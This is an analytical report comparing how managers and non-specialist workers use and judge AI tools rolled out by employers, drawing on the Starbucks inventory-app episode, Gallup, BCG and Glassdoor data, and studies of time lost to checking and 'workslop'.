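# How workers see AI tools introduced by management, and why managers' enthusiasm often fails to reach them

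## The workers, the tools and the evidence

Employers increasingly give AI tools to workers who neither build nor choose them, such as clerks, nurses, salespeople and baristas. A top-down rollout is the introduction of a tool that management has chosen, whether its use is optional, encouraged or required. In surveys, the people who order these rollouts use AI more and speak of it more favorably than the workers below them. Researchers have offered competing explanations for this gap, from fatigue with constant change to an uneven split of the gains, and some of the gap may come from how researchers measure it.

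In September 2025 Starbucks announced that workers in its North American shops would count stock such as milk and syrups by holding a tablet up to the shelves, and software from NomadGo would recognise the items. Deb Hall Lefevre, the chain's technology chief, said in a statement that staff would spend less time in the backroom and that shops with the app were already counting stock eight times as often, according to The Star's *Starbucks rolls out AI for inventory counting* (2025).

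Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, interviewed Carl Addison, a shift supervisor of nine years in Shoreline, Washington. Addison said that shops had to spend a lot of time rearranging their storerooms to suit the app, which then miscounted. If it overcounted a product, the supply system sent too little. He said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time." Starbucks withdrew it in May 2026. Waylon Cunningham reported for Reuters that the company had maintained in February that the tool improved product availability, and that it said it withdrew the app to standardise counting.

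These accounts don't directly contradict each other. Lefevre discussed how often shops counted and how long staff spent in the back, while Addison addressed whether the count was right and the work needed to prepare for it. Frequent counting with a poor tool could have improved supply across thousands of shops and still made the work worse in Shoreline. Neither account includes the figures that would settle the matter, such as the error rate per shop or the minutes per count with and without the app.

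The economist Nicholas Bloom offered two explanations for the wider gap between bosses and staff when he presented research on it, according to Fortune (2026). Employees may be realistic and their bosses credulous, or employees "probably don't see the full picture". Bloom finds the second explanation somewhat more convincing. A communications specialist in Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) leans the other way, arguing that employees are the first who can check what a company says about AI against daily work. Both can be right, since a barista knows what is on the shelf but may not see the totals that a technology chief does. So it matters a great deal who answered a survey and what they could know.

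### Two meanings of "frontline"

In this report, a non-specialist worker is someone whose job is not to build, select or manage AI systems. The term includes hospital porters and tax lawyers, but not the head of IT who chooses the vendor.

Survey firms usually sort people by rank instead, and they use "frontline" for two quite different groups. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), frontline employees are white-collar staff with no managerial duties. In *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce*, a 2025 study for UKG, which sells workforce-management software, they are people who often must be physically present at a set time and place to serve customers, make goods or deliver services. A barista is therefore frontline only by UKG's definition, while a payroll analyst who works from home and manages nobody is frontline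 only by BCG's.

So when BCG reports that frontline employees have taken AI into their daily work, it is describing office workers, including IT and data staff, some of whom are specialists. Below, a frontline worker means someone who has to work in person, and an individual contributor means an employee with no managerial duties, in an office or elsewhere.

### Tools and pressure

"AI at work" covers tools that have little in common from a worker's point of view. Some are assistants that workers consult. Starbucks's Green Dot Assist app, for example, brings up recipe cards, suggests substitute ingredients and helps with faulty machines. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are also assistants. A worker who gets a bad answer from an assistant can usually ignore it, losing only the time spent asking.

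Other AI comes inside software that people already use. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot summarises Teams meetings, drafts Word documents and starts replies in Outlook. People may hardly think of this as using AI, so two colleagues who use these features in the same way could give a pollster different answers about whether they use AI.

Systems that direct or monitor work leave workers much less choice. Starbucks's Smart Queue sets the order in which baristas make drinks, and scheduling software like UKG's helps decide who works when. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns, paces, monitors or evaluates work. The stock-counting app falls between the two categories. Staff held the tablet, but the count fed into resupply, so baristas who distrusted the number still had to work with what was delivered. Someone can like a chatbot and hate an automated rota, and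 a single question about "AI" will not show the difference.

The pressure to use AI tools also varies. Some employers only provide access, giving staff a licence and leaving its use up to them. Others also encourage use through training, praise and managers who back the tool. Use becomes expected when staff believe it will affect how their superiors judge them, though no rule sets a minimum. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that some employees lie about how much AI has helped them.

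A mandate is a rule that staff must use the tool, often with a quota or a link to performance reviews. Gong, Hou and colleagues studied a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send its internal assistant at least 200 queries a month (*When Less Is More*, 2026). Other employers set quotas in tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) or in time on the platform, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

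The lines between encouraging, expecting and requiring AI use are blurry. An expectation starts to become a mandate once appraisals cover AI use, and a team may hear an order when its manager sincerely meant encouragement. A tool can also be compulsory without a quota if it replaces an existing procedure, as Starbucks meant its app to replace some hand counts.

### What each kind of evidence can show

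The best way to measure how many workers use AI is to survey a probability panel, whose members the pollster selects at random instead of letting them volunteer. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses such a panel. Gallup weights the answers to match the US population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. It defines frequent use as use at work a few times a week or more. The results support statements about US employees in general but are weaker evidence about particular trades, because occupation and industry are not among the weights Gallup lists. Small changes to a question can also make results hard to compare over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup began to accept "don't know" when it asked whether an employer had adopted AI, and it warns readers not to compare the results directly with earlier ones.

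Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the pollster found them. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares two European surveys from 2024. In one, interviewers met workers face to face. In the other, IT managers or senior IT professionals filled in an online form on behalf of organisations with at least ten employees, which leaves out about a quarter of the workforce. The two mostly agree where AI use is low. But in a few places workers reported a lot of use while firms reported only modest adoption, which would fit staff picking up tools on their own initiative.

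Surveys of firms generally have this blind spot. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, note that even large surveys typically question only one or a few people per company, most often senior managers. They also list three recent estimates of AI adoption by firms: 18%, 43% and 69%. A spread that wide reflects differences in method more than differences among firms.

Other evidence comes from opt-in surveys, which companies that sell software, training or advice often pay for. In a typical example, the polling company Walr surveyed 8,200 people in ten countries for UKG. They had signed up for survey panels and received a small payment for answering. UKG reports a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, which is questionable because a margin of error measures chance variation in a random sample, and this sample was not random. Even for a random sample, 0.8 would be too small for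 many of the answers. The usual 95% formula for a share p among n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.1 points for 8,200 people and an answer near 50%. A larger concern, which the formula doesn't account for, is that people who join paid panels may differ from people who don't.

UKG's report ends by arguing for scheduling and payroll software. BCG, which sells advice to executives, concludes that strategy matters more than tools. These commercial interests are a reason to check which questions the companies chose to ask and which results they put in headlines, but they don't make the answers false, and UKG published many findings that are awkward for a company selling AI. Comparisons within one of these surveys, such as managers against staff or this year against last, are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, provided both groups were recruited the same way.

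People's motives can distort their survey answers, whatever the sampling method. Keum and Wang suspect that executives overstate the adoption and benefits of AI, while employees understate them because they fear being replaced or given higher targets. In Hale's report, however, employees overstate. An analyst therefore can't correct for the distortion by adjusting every worker's answer up or down by a fixed amount.

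People who write employer reviews are not prompted by a pollster's questions. Keum and Wang analysed about 12 million reviews of US employers on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees describe their workplaces anonymously. The reviews carry job titles, so they could compare senior and junior people in the same firm, year and occupation, a comparison that national polls rarely allow. But posting is voluntary, and only 0.91% of the 2026 reviews mention AI, so those that do may not represent workers' views generally. Keum and Wang found no shift in the seniority of reviewers during the AI boom, which is some reassurance about who posts, but less about which of them mention AI. Among US claims adjusters' reviews that did mention it, 98% were negative, according to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, but that figure does not show what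 share of all adjusters dislike it.

Interviews are very good for showing how something goes wrong but useless for estimating what share of workers it affects. Addison could explain how a bad count leads to an empty shelf. Steve McGarvey, a designer who makes websites usable for visually impaired people, told the Wall Street Journal that when he asked a language model for accessibility fixes, it repeatedly gave him completely wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Head in the Cloud*. In a survey about hours saved, his experience would appear only as a zero. But reporters look for people with a story to tell, and so do companies. Starbucks answered Rogelberg's questions with a handful of staff comments it had chosen.

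Usage logs don't depend on workers' memory or candour, but they record less than their owners tend to assume. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has performed one intentional action in the past 28 days as active, so it doesn't distinguish someone who dabbles twice a week from someone whose whole job has changed. Young is a consultant promoting a rival measuring scheme, but the criticism holds without it. Microsoft also publishes a finer scale, which labels people "habitual" only if they used Copilot in at least nine of the last twelve weeks, but that scale also counts actions and can't show whether any of them helped.

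Staff can also run queries just to raise their logged usage. At the medical-device company, Gong and colleagues found that monthly counts clustered at the 200-query threshold and that 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. Logs from one vendor also miss people's use of other vendors' tools. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which compares how studies measure AI use, notes that a study based on ChatGPT Enterprise accounts necessarily covers only one vendor's product, and that it classifies the tasks in messages without capturing what users were trying to achieve.

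In an experiment, Samuel Meyers and colleagues asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report, and varied whether the employee had used AI. An employee who had not used AI had a 68% chance of winning their trust, compared with 24% for one who had, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*. The experiment isolates the effect of knowing about the AI, because the supervisors were not judging the quality of the work. In a real office, supervisors would usually know the employee and could read the report, so the gap might well be smaller.

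Gong and colleagues used a natural experiment instead. The company later halved its quota at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches under the old and new quotas. They studied real work with real consequences, but only at one company, and the findings may not carry over to a hospital or a call centre.

### Percentages of whom

A percentage about AI use at work can change several-fold depending on the group it describes. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people buys 400 licences. In a given month, 300 of the licence holders try the tool, 100 use it regularly, and 50 of those regular users save a day a week. The firm can truthfully report that 75% of staff with access are active. Microsoft calculates its "active users rate" this way, dividing active users by licensed users. The firm can also report that half of regular users save a day a week, or that 5% of all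 staff do.

In BCG's survey, 42% of the individual contributors who use AI regularly said they saved at least a workday per week. Regular users were 74% of individual contributors, so the share of all individual contributors is closer to 31%. That figure is rough because BCG dropped outliers from the question about time saved but not from the one about regular use. BCG's "overall" results also give leaders too much weight, because leaders, managers and individual contributors each make up about a third of the sample, and hardly any workforce has as many leaders as individual contributors.

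Even Gallup confuses the share of employees with the share of organisations. It reports that 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, then a few lines later gives the figure as 49% of US organisations. A company with 50,000 staff counts 50,000 times among employees but only once among organisations, so if large employers are quicker to adopt AI, the share of organisations is below 49%.

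## How far managers and staff differ in use and opinion

Managers and staff can differ in how often they use AI (the use gap), how much they say it helps them (the benefit gap) and how they feel about it (the opinion gap). These gaps don't have to match in size or direction. For example, a payroll clerk might use an assistant every day because her boss expects it, save a little time and resent having to use it, while a director who opens the same tool once a fortnight might think it an excellent purchase.

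### Frequent use since 2023

In 2023, 17% of US leaders, 15% of managers and 9% of individual contributors used AI at work a few times a week or more. By the second quarter of 2026, those shares had reached 51%, 36% and 26%, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

The gap in frequent AI use between leaders and individual contributors tripled, from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 25 in 2026, because frequent use roughly tripled in both groups. Leaders remained about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users (1.9 times in 2023 and 2.0 times in 2026).

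The gap in percentage points is the better guide to who is getting regular practice with AI. In every 100 people at each level, 25 more leaders than individual contributors now get it. The ratio is better for judging whether use is growing proportionally faster among leaders, and it gives little sign of that. However, the ratio has changed more among people who do *not* use AI frequently. Individual contributors were 1.1 times as likely as leaders to be in that group in 2023 (91% against 83%) and 1.5 times as likely in 2026 (74% against 49%).

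Leaders are now much further ahead of everyone below them, including the managers who have to carry out their rollouts. Their lead over managers grew from 2 points in 2023 to 15 now. Over the same period, managers' lead over individual contributors grew from 6 points to 10, while the ratio between those two groups fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

In BCG's surveys, by contrast, the gap in regular use between leaders and individual contributors shrank from 34 points in 2025 to 19 in 2026. BCG counts people as regular users if they use AI daily or several times a week, which is nearly the same as Gallup's definition of frequent use. In the table below, the rows for US employees come from Gallup and the rows for white-collar staff come from BCG, which surveyed 14 countries and regions in 2026.

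| Group and date | Leaders | Managers | Individual contributors | Gap, leaders to individual contributors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employees, 2023 | 17% | 15% | 9% | 8 points | 1.9 |
| US employees, late 2025 | 44% | 30% | 23% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| US employees, spring 2026 | 51% | 36% | 26% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| White-collar staff, 2023 | 80% | 46% | 20% | 60 points | 4.0 |
| White-collar staff, 2024 | 88% | 64% | 52% | 36 points | 1.7 |
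| White-collar staff, 2025 | 85% | 78% | 51% | 34 points | 1.7 |
| White-collar staff, 2026 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 19 points | 1.3 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whom the two firms survey. Gallup's individual contributors include cashiers, nurses and machine operators, while BCG's do not. BCG's respondents also all work for companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Regular use among BCG's individual contributors varies by country, from 95% in India down to 62% in the US, France and Italy. But even 62% is more than twice Gallup's figure for American individual contributors, so the mix of countries can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

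BCG's leaders also had less room to rise, since they were already at 85% in 2025 and could gain only 15 more points, while individual contributors could gain 49. When a technology reaches one group before another, the gap between them tends to widen while the first group climbs and to narrow once that group has little room left to rise. Gallup's population may be at the earlier stage and BCG's at the later one. If so, both firms are right, and Gallup's gap should start to close in a few years. But the gap may not close if a large share of jobs have little use for AI, because individual contributors would then level off well below their leaders.

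In BCG's surveys, regular use among individual contributors did not change between 2024 and 2025, then rose by 23 points in a single year, more than Gallup recorded in three. The rise may reflect a real change, since respondents also reported AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) in their companies' workflows more than twice as often as in 2025. But part of it could come from a change in who answered the survey.

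### Is it rank or the kind of work?

Leaders, unlike baristas, tend to spend their days writing, planning and analysing, which chatbots do well. In the last quarter of 2025, 40% of US employees in remote-capable jobs used AI frequently, compared with 17% of those in other jobs, Kemp reported in the Gallup article *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. A job is remote-capable if the employee could reasonably do it from home, even if they go to an office. Kemp thinks this difference in jobs explains part of the gap in AI use between leaders and other employees.

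An example with partly invented numbers shows how large that part could be. Suppose that, whatever their rank, people in remote-capable jobs have a 40% chance of being frequent users and everyone else has a 17% chance. Suppose also that 90% of leaders have remote-capable jobs, but only 35% of individual contributors do. Frequent use would then be about 38% among leaders (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 17) and about 25% among individual contributors (0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 17), a gap of 13 points that comes entirely from the kinds of jobs they hold.

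The actual gap that quarter was 21 points, with frequent use at 44% among leaders and 23% among individual contributors. Because the example's two shares of remote-capable jobs are made up, we can't conclude that job type accounts for 13 of those points. But whether a job can be done remotely can't explain the whole gap. If it did, frequent use among leaders could not exceed 40%, even if all of them could work from home, and it was 44%.

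The gap in use between managers and staff could still come from the content of their work. A head of strategy and a data-entry clerk can both work from home, but the head of strategy spends much more of the day drafting and summarising. In BCG's survey, regular use among individual contributors ranges from 61% in operations and production to 88% in IT. That 27-point spread is wider than the 19-point gap between leaders and individual contributors overall.

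Unequal access to the tools is another possible explanation for the gap in use between ranks. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* gives separate results for organisations that make AI available. In those organisations, 67% of leaders used it frequently, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors. The figures for leaders and individual contributors were each 23 points higher than for the same ranks among all US employees a few months earlier, so the gap between them was still 21 points, although the ratio was lower, at 1.5. Giving everyone a licence might raise use at every rank but leave the gap in percentage points about the same.

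Even this comparison probably understates how far individual contributors trail managers and leaders in AI use. Gallup counts a workplace as having adopted AI only if the employee answering says it has. In the third quarter of 2025, 26% of individual contributors did not know whether their employer had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders, according to HR Grapevine (2025). The comparison leaves these people out, and they are unlikely to be heavy users of their employer's AI tools.

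Keum and Wang's study of Glassdoor reviews is the best attempt to separate rank from occupation, though it measures how often people mention AI, not how often they use it. It sorts reviewers into seven levels, from entry level to senior executive. Before controlling for employer, each step up was associated with an increase in AI mentions of between 45% and 116% of the average. Comparing people within the same firm cut that effect by about half. Also matching them by year and occupation made little further difference, so the remaining effect can't be due to senior people having different occupations or working for employers that are keener on AI.

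Keum and Wang acknowledge that a senior employee who finds AI tools unremarkable may never mention them. People in the same occupation also do different work at different ranks. In a law firm, for example, a senior partner reviews the memos that a new associate writes. No survey can hold the work completely constant and vary only the rank, because much of the difference between ranks is in the work itself.

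### Staff who have the tools and leave them alone

In its February survey, Gallup also asked people whose organisations had AI why they rarely or never used it. Among those who never used it, 46% said they preferred to keep working as they did, 43% cited data privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% didn't believe it could help with their work. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason.

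Infrequent users gave the same reasons less often, but the gap varied. Privacy concerns were nearly as common among them as among non-users, at 38%, and 36% preferred their current way of working. Only 25% objected on ethical grounds, and 22% thought AI couldn't help. Kemp concludes that doubts about usefulness and ethics are the main difference between people who never use AI and those who use it occasionally. That seems right, and it is evidence that non-users need more than training or reassurance about data security, since training doesn't resolve an ethical objection.

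The most common reason, a preference for the current way of working, is harder to interpret. For some people it surely reflects inertia, but a bookkeeper who tried the assistant for a week and found her spreadsheet quicker would choose the same answer. In an earlier article, Kemp called lack of utility the most common barrier to use, and some of the people who prefer their current way of working may do so because they don't find the tools useful.

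These answers combine employees of every rank, so they don't directly explain why individual contributors lag behind leaders. But they fit the evidence on job content, since people whose jobs include few tasks AI can do should be more likely to say it can't help them. Frequent use is also much more common among people whose managers support it.

### Executives who use AI less than their workers

One well-known survey appears to contradict Gallup's finding that leaders use AI far more than employees do. Zillman (2026) reported in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* that US business leaders used AI for 1.7 hours a week and their employees for 1.8. Executives across four countries averaged 1.5 hours, and 28% of them never used it.

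The numbers come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The sample is unusually good. Central banks helped to recruit most of it, the executives received no payment, and Atlanta Federal Reserve staff verified the identities of those in the US.

But the comparison between executives and workers is weaker than either figure alone. The executives chose from four answers: not at all, up to one hour a week, one to five hours, or more than five. The researchers counted these as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours. Across the four countries, 41% chose up to an hour, 24% one to five and 7% more than five, so the average is 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5, or about 1.45 hours.

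A good part of that average depends on the guess that the heaviest users average 7.5 hours. If they average 10 hours, the total rises by 0.07 × 2.5 hours, or about ten minutes a week. The difference between American executives and employees is six minutes, so if roughly 7% of American executives are also heavy users, this modest change would put them ahead of their workers.

The employees and executives answered different questions. About 3,000 American employees said whether they had used generative AI for their job in the previous week and, if so, how long on average they actively used it on the days they did. The executives described a "typical" week and AI technologies in general. Recalling last week and summing up a typical one can easily give answers that differ by more than six minutes. Yotzov and colleagues themselves say that the two groups use AI for about the same amount of time,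 which is a fairer summary than the headline.

The groups also differ from those in Gallup's series. The executives were mostly CEOs, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, and CEOs used AI more than the others. The "employees" were workers of all ranks, including some managers, and did not necessarily work for the same firms as the executives.

Even with all those corrections, executives don't appear to be heavy users. This is compatible with Gallup's figures, which measure how often people use AI, whereas Yotzov and colleagues estimate hours. In the Yotzov survey, 72% of executives used AI in a typical week, but those users averaged only about two hours. In Gallup's survey from late 2025, 26% of employees used AI a few times a week and 46% used it at least a few times a year. If the share using it in any given week was between those two figures, an average of 1.8 hours across all workers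 implies between four and seven hours for each user. This is only a rough check because it mixes two surveys, but it suggests that many executives use AI a little, while a smaller share of workers use it for much longer.

This would fit how executives work. A finance chief might ask for a summary before each meeting, and a customer-service agent might keep an assistant open through a whole shift. It also gives some support to the complaint behind the headline, because a boss who uses AI for two hours a week may have little idea what using it for six is like. The figures have probably changed since. In the UK, the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25% between early 2025 and the following winter, and executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

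### Who says that AI helps

Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026, 65% of workers whose employers had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Fewer than one in ten said it had had a negative effect, which leaves about a quarter who noticed little effect. Gallup found the same 65% in May.

The 65% again covers only employees who said that their organisation had integrated AI. They made up 47% of US employees in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, so the 65% amounts to about 31% of all employees. Some of the other 53% may benefit from tools they found for themselves, but this question wouldn't show it.

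Among people who use AI at least a few times a year, 21% of leaders said its effect on their productivity was extremely positive, the strongest answer, compared with 13% of individual contributors. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the gap in frequent use. It can't be explained just by more individual contributors never using AI, because the comparison leaves out people who never use it.

The gap between the gains leaders and staff report could easily arise from how they use the tools. Among people who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% reported a productivity gain of any size. The share rose to 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six and 90% for seven or more. Leaders use AI more often, and Gallup's frequent users also use it for a wider range of tasks, so leaders would probably report larger gains even if each task went equally well at every rank. Kemp warns against concluding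 that more uses cause more benefit. People who get good results look for further uses, and some jobs offer more of them.

Gains also vary by task. They are most common among people who use AI for coding or automating processes (77% for each), building slide decks (76%) or analysing data (75%), and less common among those who use it for writing and editing (68%) or search and research (65%). But writing and search are the most common uses, each reported by about half of AI users, while only 16% use it for coding. Service workers and office administrative staff are more likely than others to report little effect or a negative one. Healthcare workers who use AI, however, are among the most likely to report gains, so people whose jobs require physical presence can still benefit.

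These are all people's own ratings, and people may feel more productive without saving time. BCG's respondents also estimated how many hours they saved, and leaders again reported the most.

Executives are more sceptical than employees about what AI has done for their firms so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed sales per employee at their firm over the previous three years. American employees rated the effect on their firms' productivity more favourably. Over the next three years, however, US executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3%, while employees expect 0.9%. Executives' enthusiasm therefore rests mainly on a forecast, which helps to explain why they press so hard for AI despite having seen little benefit yet.

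### Opinion in employer reviews

Executives often misjudge how their staff feel. Keum and Wang cite a BCG survey in which 76% of executives thought employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were. These figures don't show how enthusiastic the executives were themselves, which we would need to know to compare the two groups' opinions.

Glassdoor has the largest collection of such opinions. For *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026), its economists searched 6.4 million reviews by current US employees, written between January 2019 and May 2026, for terms such as "AI", "LLM" and "ChatGPT". Each review has separate fields for the good and bad points of the workplace. A review counts as positive if it mentions AI only among the good points, negative if it does so only among the bad points, and mixed if it mentions AI in both fields.

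The share of reviews mentioning AI that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 55% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026), which summarises a further Glassdoor report from August. In 2026, 53% of these reviews were negative and 4% were mixed.

The share of reviews that mention AI also grew, and in May 2026 it was 3.4 times what it had been a year earlier. Of every 100 mentions in 2025, 55 were positive and 41 negative. Those 100 would now be 340, with about 146 positive and 180 negative. This estimate is rough, because Glassdoor calculated the growth from May to May and the positive and negative shares by calendar year. But it suggests that praise for AI more than doubled while criticism more than quadrupled.

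The long fall from 81% is harder to interpret than the recent one. Before ChatGPT, an employee who mentioned AI in a review probably worked for a company that built it, and would often list an exciting product among the good points. By 2026, accountants and customer-service agents were reviewing software their employers had given them. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a change in who was writing about AI rather than a change in opinion.

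A shift toward junior reviewers is a less likely cause of the fall in the positive percentage. Keum and Wang found that between 2021 and 2026 mentions of AI grew about elevenfold among directors and ninefold among managers, but much less among junior staff. Senior people write about AI more favourably, so their growing share of the mentions should have raised the positive percentage.

The August report, by the economist Chris Martin, also sorted the more detailed negative comments by complaint. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, quotes the list:

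- replacement by AI, 20%
- being made to use AI tools, 14%
- a focus on AI at the expense of the core business, 13%
- AI in staff communications or surveillance, 10%
- an employer that moves too slowly on AI, 9%
- unrealistic expectations of what AI will achieve, 8%
- a line of business that AI is likely to disrupt, 7%

The fifth complaint reveals a flaw in the method, which counts employees as negative about AI when they say among the bad points that they want more of it. If 9% of all the negative mentions were of this kind, they would account for about 5 of the 53 percentage points. Counting them as positive instead would leave each side at about 48%. There would still be a fall since 2025, but negative mentions would no longer be in the majority.

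Positive mentions have a similar problem. According to the summary in HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, 44% of the detailed ones praised the company for benefiting from the AI boom, and 41% praised its tools, training and support. Praise for a company's success in the AI market doesn't show whether employees like the AI tools they use at work.

Fear for jobs is the most common theme in the detailed criticism, but it makes up only a fifth of it. It also seems at odds with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which American employees expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by about 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. Yet 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Perhaps most people expect the losses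 to happen elsewhere, and those who expect them at their own firm write reviews about it.

Company leaders were the most positive group in the reviews, with 67% of their mentions of AI favourable, compared with 43% overall. Insurance claims adjusters were the least positive. Within firms, Keum and Wang found that senior staff were more likely to mention AI among both the good points and the bad points, but the link with seniority was more than twice as strong for the good points. Junior reviewers are therefore more likely to leave AI out than to criticise it. When they do mention it, they tend to write about skills, careers, culture and relations with colleagues, while senior staff write about strategy, innovation and productivity.

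Merchant, an openly pro-labour journalist, argues that workers' feelings about AI depend on power, and that people like it if they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance. The leaders' ratings and the complaints about being made to use AI fit this. But recruiters and data analysts, few of whom run companies, were also among the most positive groups. Merchant also suggests that the more workers are exposed to AI, the less they like it. Glassdoor's results don't support that, since people in the most exposed occupations were somewhat more positive than those in some less exposed ones.

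Opinion also differed by sex. Women's mentions of AI were positive 32% of the time, and men's 45%. The gap was widest in Generation Z, at 21% for women and 42% for men, and differences in occupation and industry did not explain it. If women hold fewer senior posts, some of the apparent effect of rank could be due to sex, or the other way round.

Reviewers who criticised AI gave senior management an average of 1.9 out of 5, while those who praised it gave 4.0, Axios reported. A bad AI rollout could lower people's opinion of their leaders, but people who already distrust their leaders or are unhappy about something else could just as well dislike whatever those leaders introduce. A quarter of the reviews that criticised AI also mentioned layoffs.

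Glassdoor's economists looked for a wider effect on satisfaction by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with all the others, before and after 2022, using 7.25 million reviews. Overall ratings in the exposed occupations did not change significantly relative to the rest, even among people early in their careers. This is reassuring for workers in exposed occupations, such as translators and web developers, but less so for workers in general, because a worry that spread evenly across all jobs would not show up in the comparison. Glassdoor thinks the worry may be that broad.

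Americans in general have also become more negative about AI. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. Some of the recent change in reviews may therefore reflect this wider shift and have little to do with any employer's tools. The overall share was already 40% in 2023, though, so opinion hasn't worsened steadily.

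People who use AI regularly are much more positive about it when surveyed directly. In BCG's 2026 survey, 67% of regular users said they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, including 77% of leaders, 65% of managers and 57% of individual contributors. Leaders were also the most likely to report more mental strain, at 48%, compared with 37% of individual contributors, so some people evidently experienced both.

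BCG asked only regular users this question, which leaves out anyone who tried AI and gave up. Regular users who enjoy work more make up about 72% of all leaders in the survey and 42% of all individual contributors, which widens the gap in enjoyment from 20 points to about 29. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on a survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, describes a similar split. Job satisfaction in the US had reached a record high, but workers who felt threatened by AI scored more than 25 points lower on engagement, effort and intention to stay than workers who felt optimistic about its effect on their careers.

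Among workers whose employers have AI, 65% report a gain in productivity, yet most reviews that mention AI criticise it. These findings are compatible, because very few reviews mention AI at all and hardly any of the leading complaints on Glassdoor's list are about whether the tools work. Most are about jobs, compulsion, surveillance and the priorities of the people in charge. A worker can truthfully report that a chatbot makes her faster and still write an angry review about being ordered to use it.

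## Time saved and time lost

When an employee tells a pollster that AI saves her five hours a week, she may or may not have subtracted the time she spends on extra tasks that AI creates. Her answer is the perceived time saved. It could be closer to the gross time saved, which is how much less time she spends producing the work, or to the net time saved, which is what remains after subtracting the time those extra tasks take.

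For one worker over one week, the calculation is:

net time saved = gross saving − prompting − checking − correcting one's own AI output − repairing what colleagues send

People fixed each other's work long before chatbots, so the last item should include only the extra repairs that AI causes.

Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 active AI users in November 2025 who worked full-time at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. Of these, 85% said they saved between one and seven hours a week. But nearly 40% of the time saved went on correcting errors, rewriting text and verifying output.

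Suppose AI gives an HR administrator a gross saving of five hours a week. She spends half an hour prompting and, at Workday's rate, two hours checking and correcting the output. She spends another 45 minutes repairing documents her colleagues wrote with AI. Her net saving is 5 − 0.5 − 2 − 0.75, or 1.75 hours, about a third of what her boss would count by looking at how fast she drafts. A colleague who never uses AI but receives the same documents loses 45 minutes.

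Only 14% of Workday's respondents consistently got clear, positive net results from AI. The other 86% did not necessarily lose time, because their results may have varied by task. Workday blames the rework on "one-size-fits-all" tools and sells an alternative to them, so there is more reason to doubt its explanation than its figures.

Checking is the easiest of these demands on workers' time to skip. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same AI model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six minutes. A survey of hours saved would rank the second analyst higher, even though somebody else will have to deal with the two errors left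 in the brief.

Lijo therefore recommends measuring errors as well as time, and working out how long an error can take to fix before the tool is no longer worth using. This break-even point is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using if an error takes less than ten hours to fix. Errors in internal meeting notes would easily meet that condition, but errors in a tax return might not.

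### When the recipient does the work

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to fix. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the US. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that in the previous month, 40% had received workslop and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Landymore's *Companies Are Being Torn Apart by AI "Workslop," Stanford Research Finds* quotes a retail director who described checking the information, arranging meetings with other supervisors about it and then redoing the work.

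Recipients estimated that each instance took them an hour and 56 minutes. The researchers used recipients' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. If 40% of employees are affected at a company of 10,000 people, that comes to about $8.9 million a year (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12), which BetterUp rounds up to $9 million.

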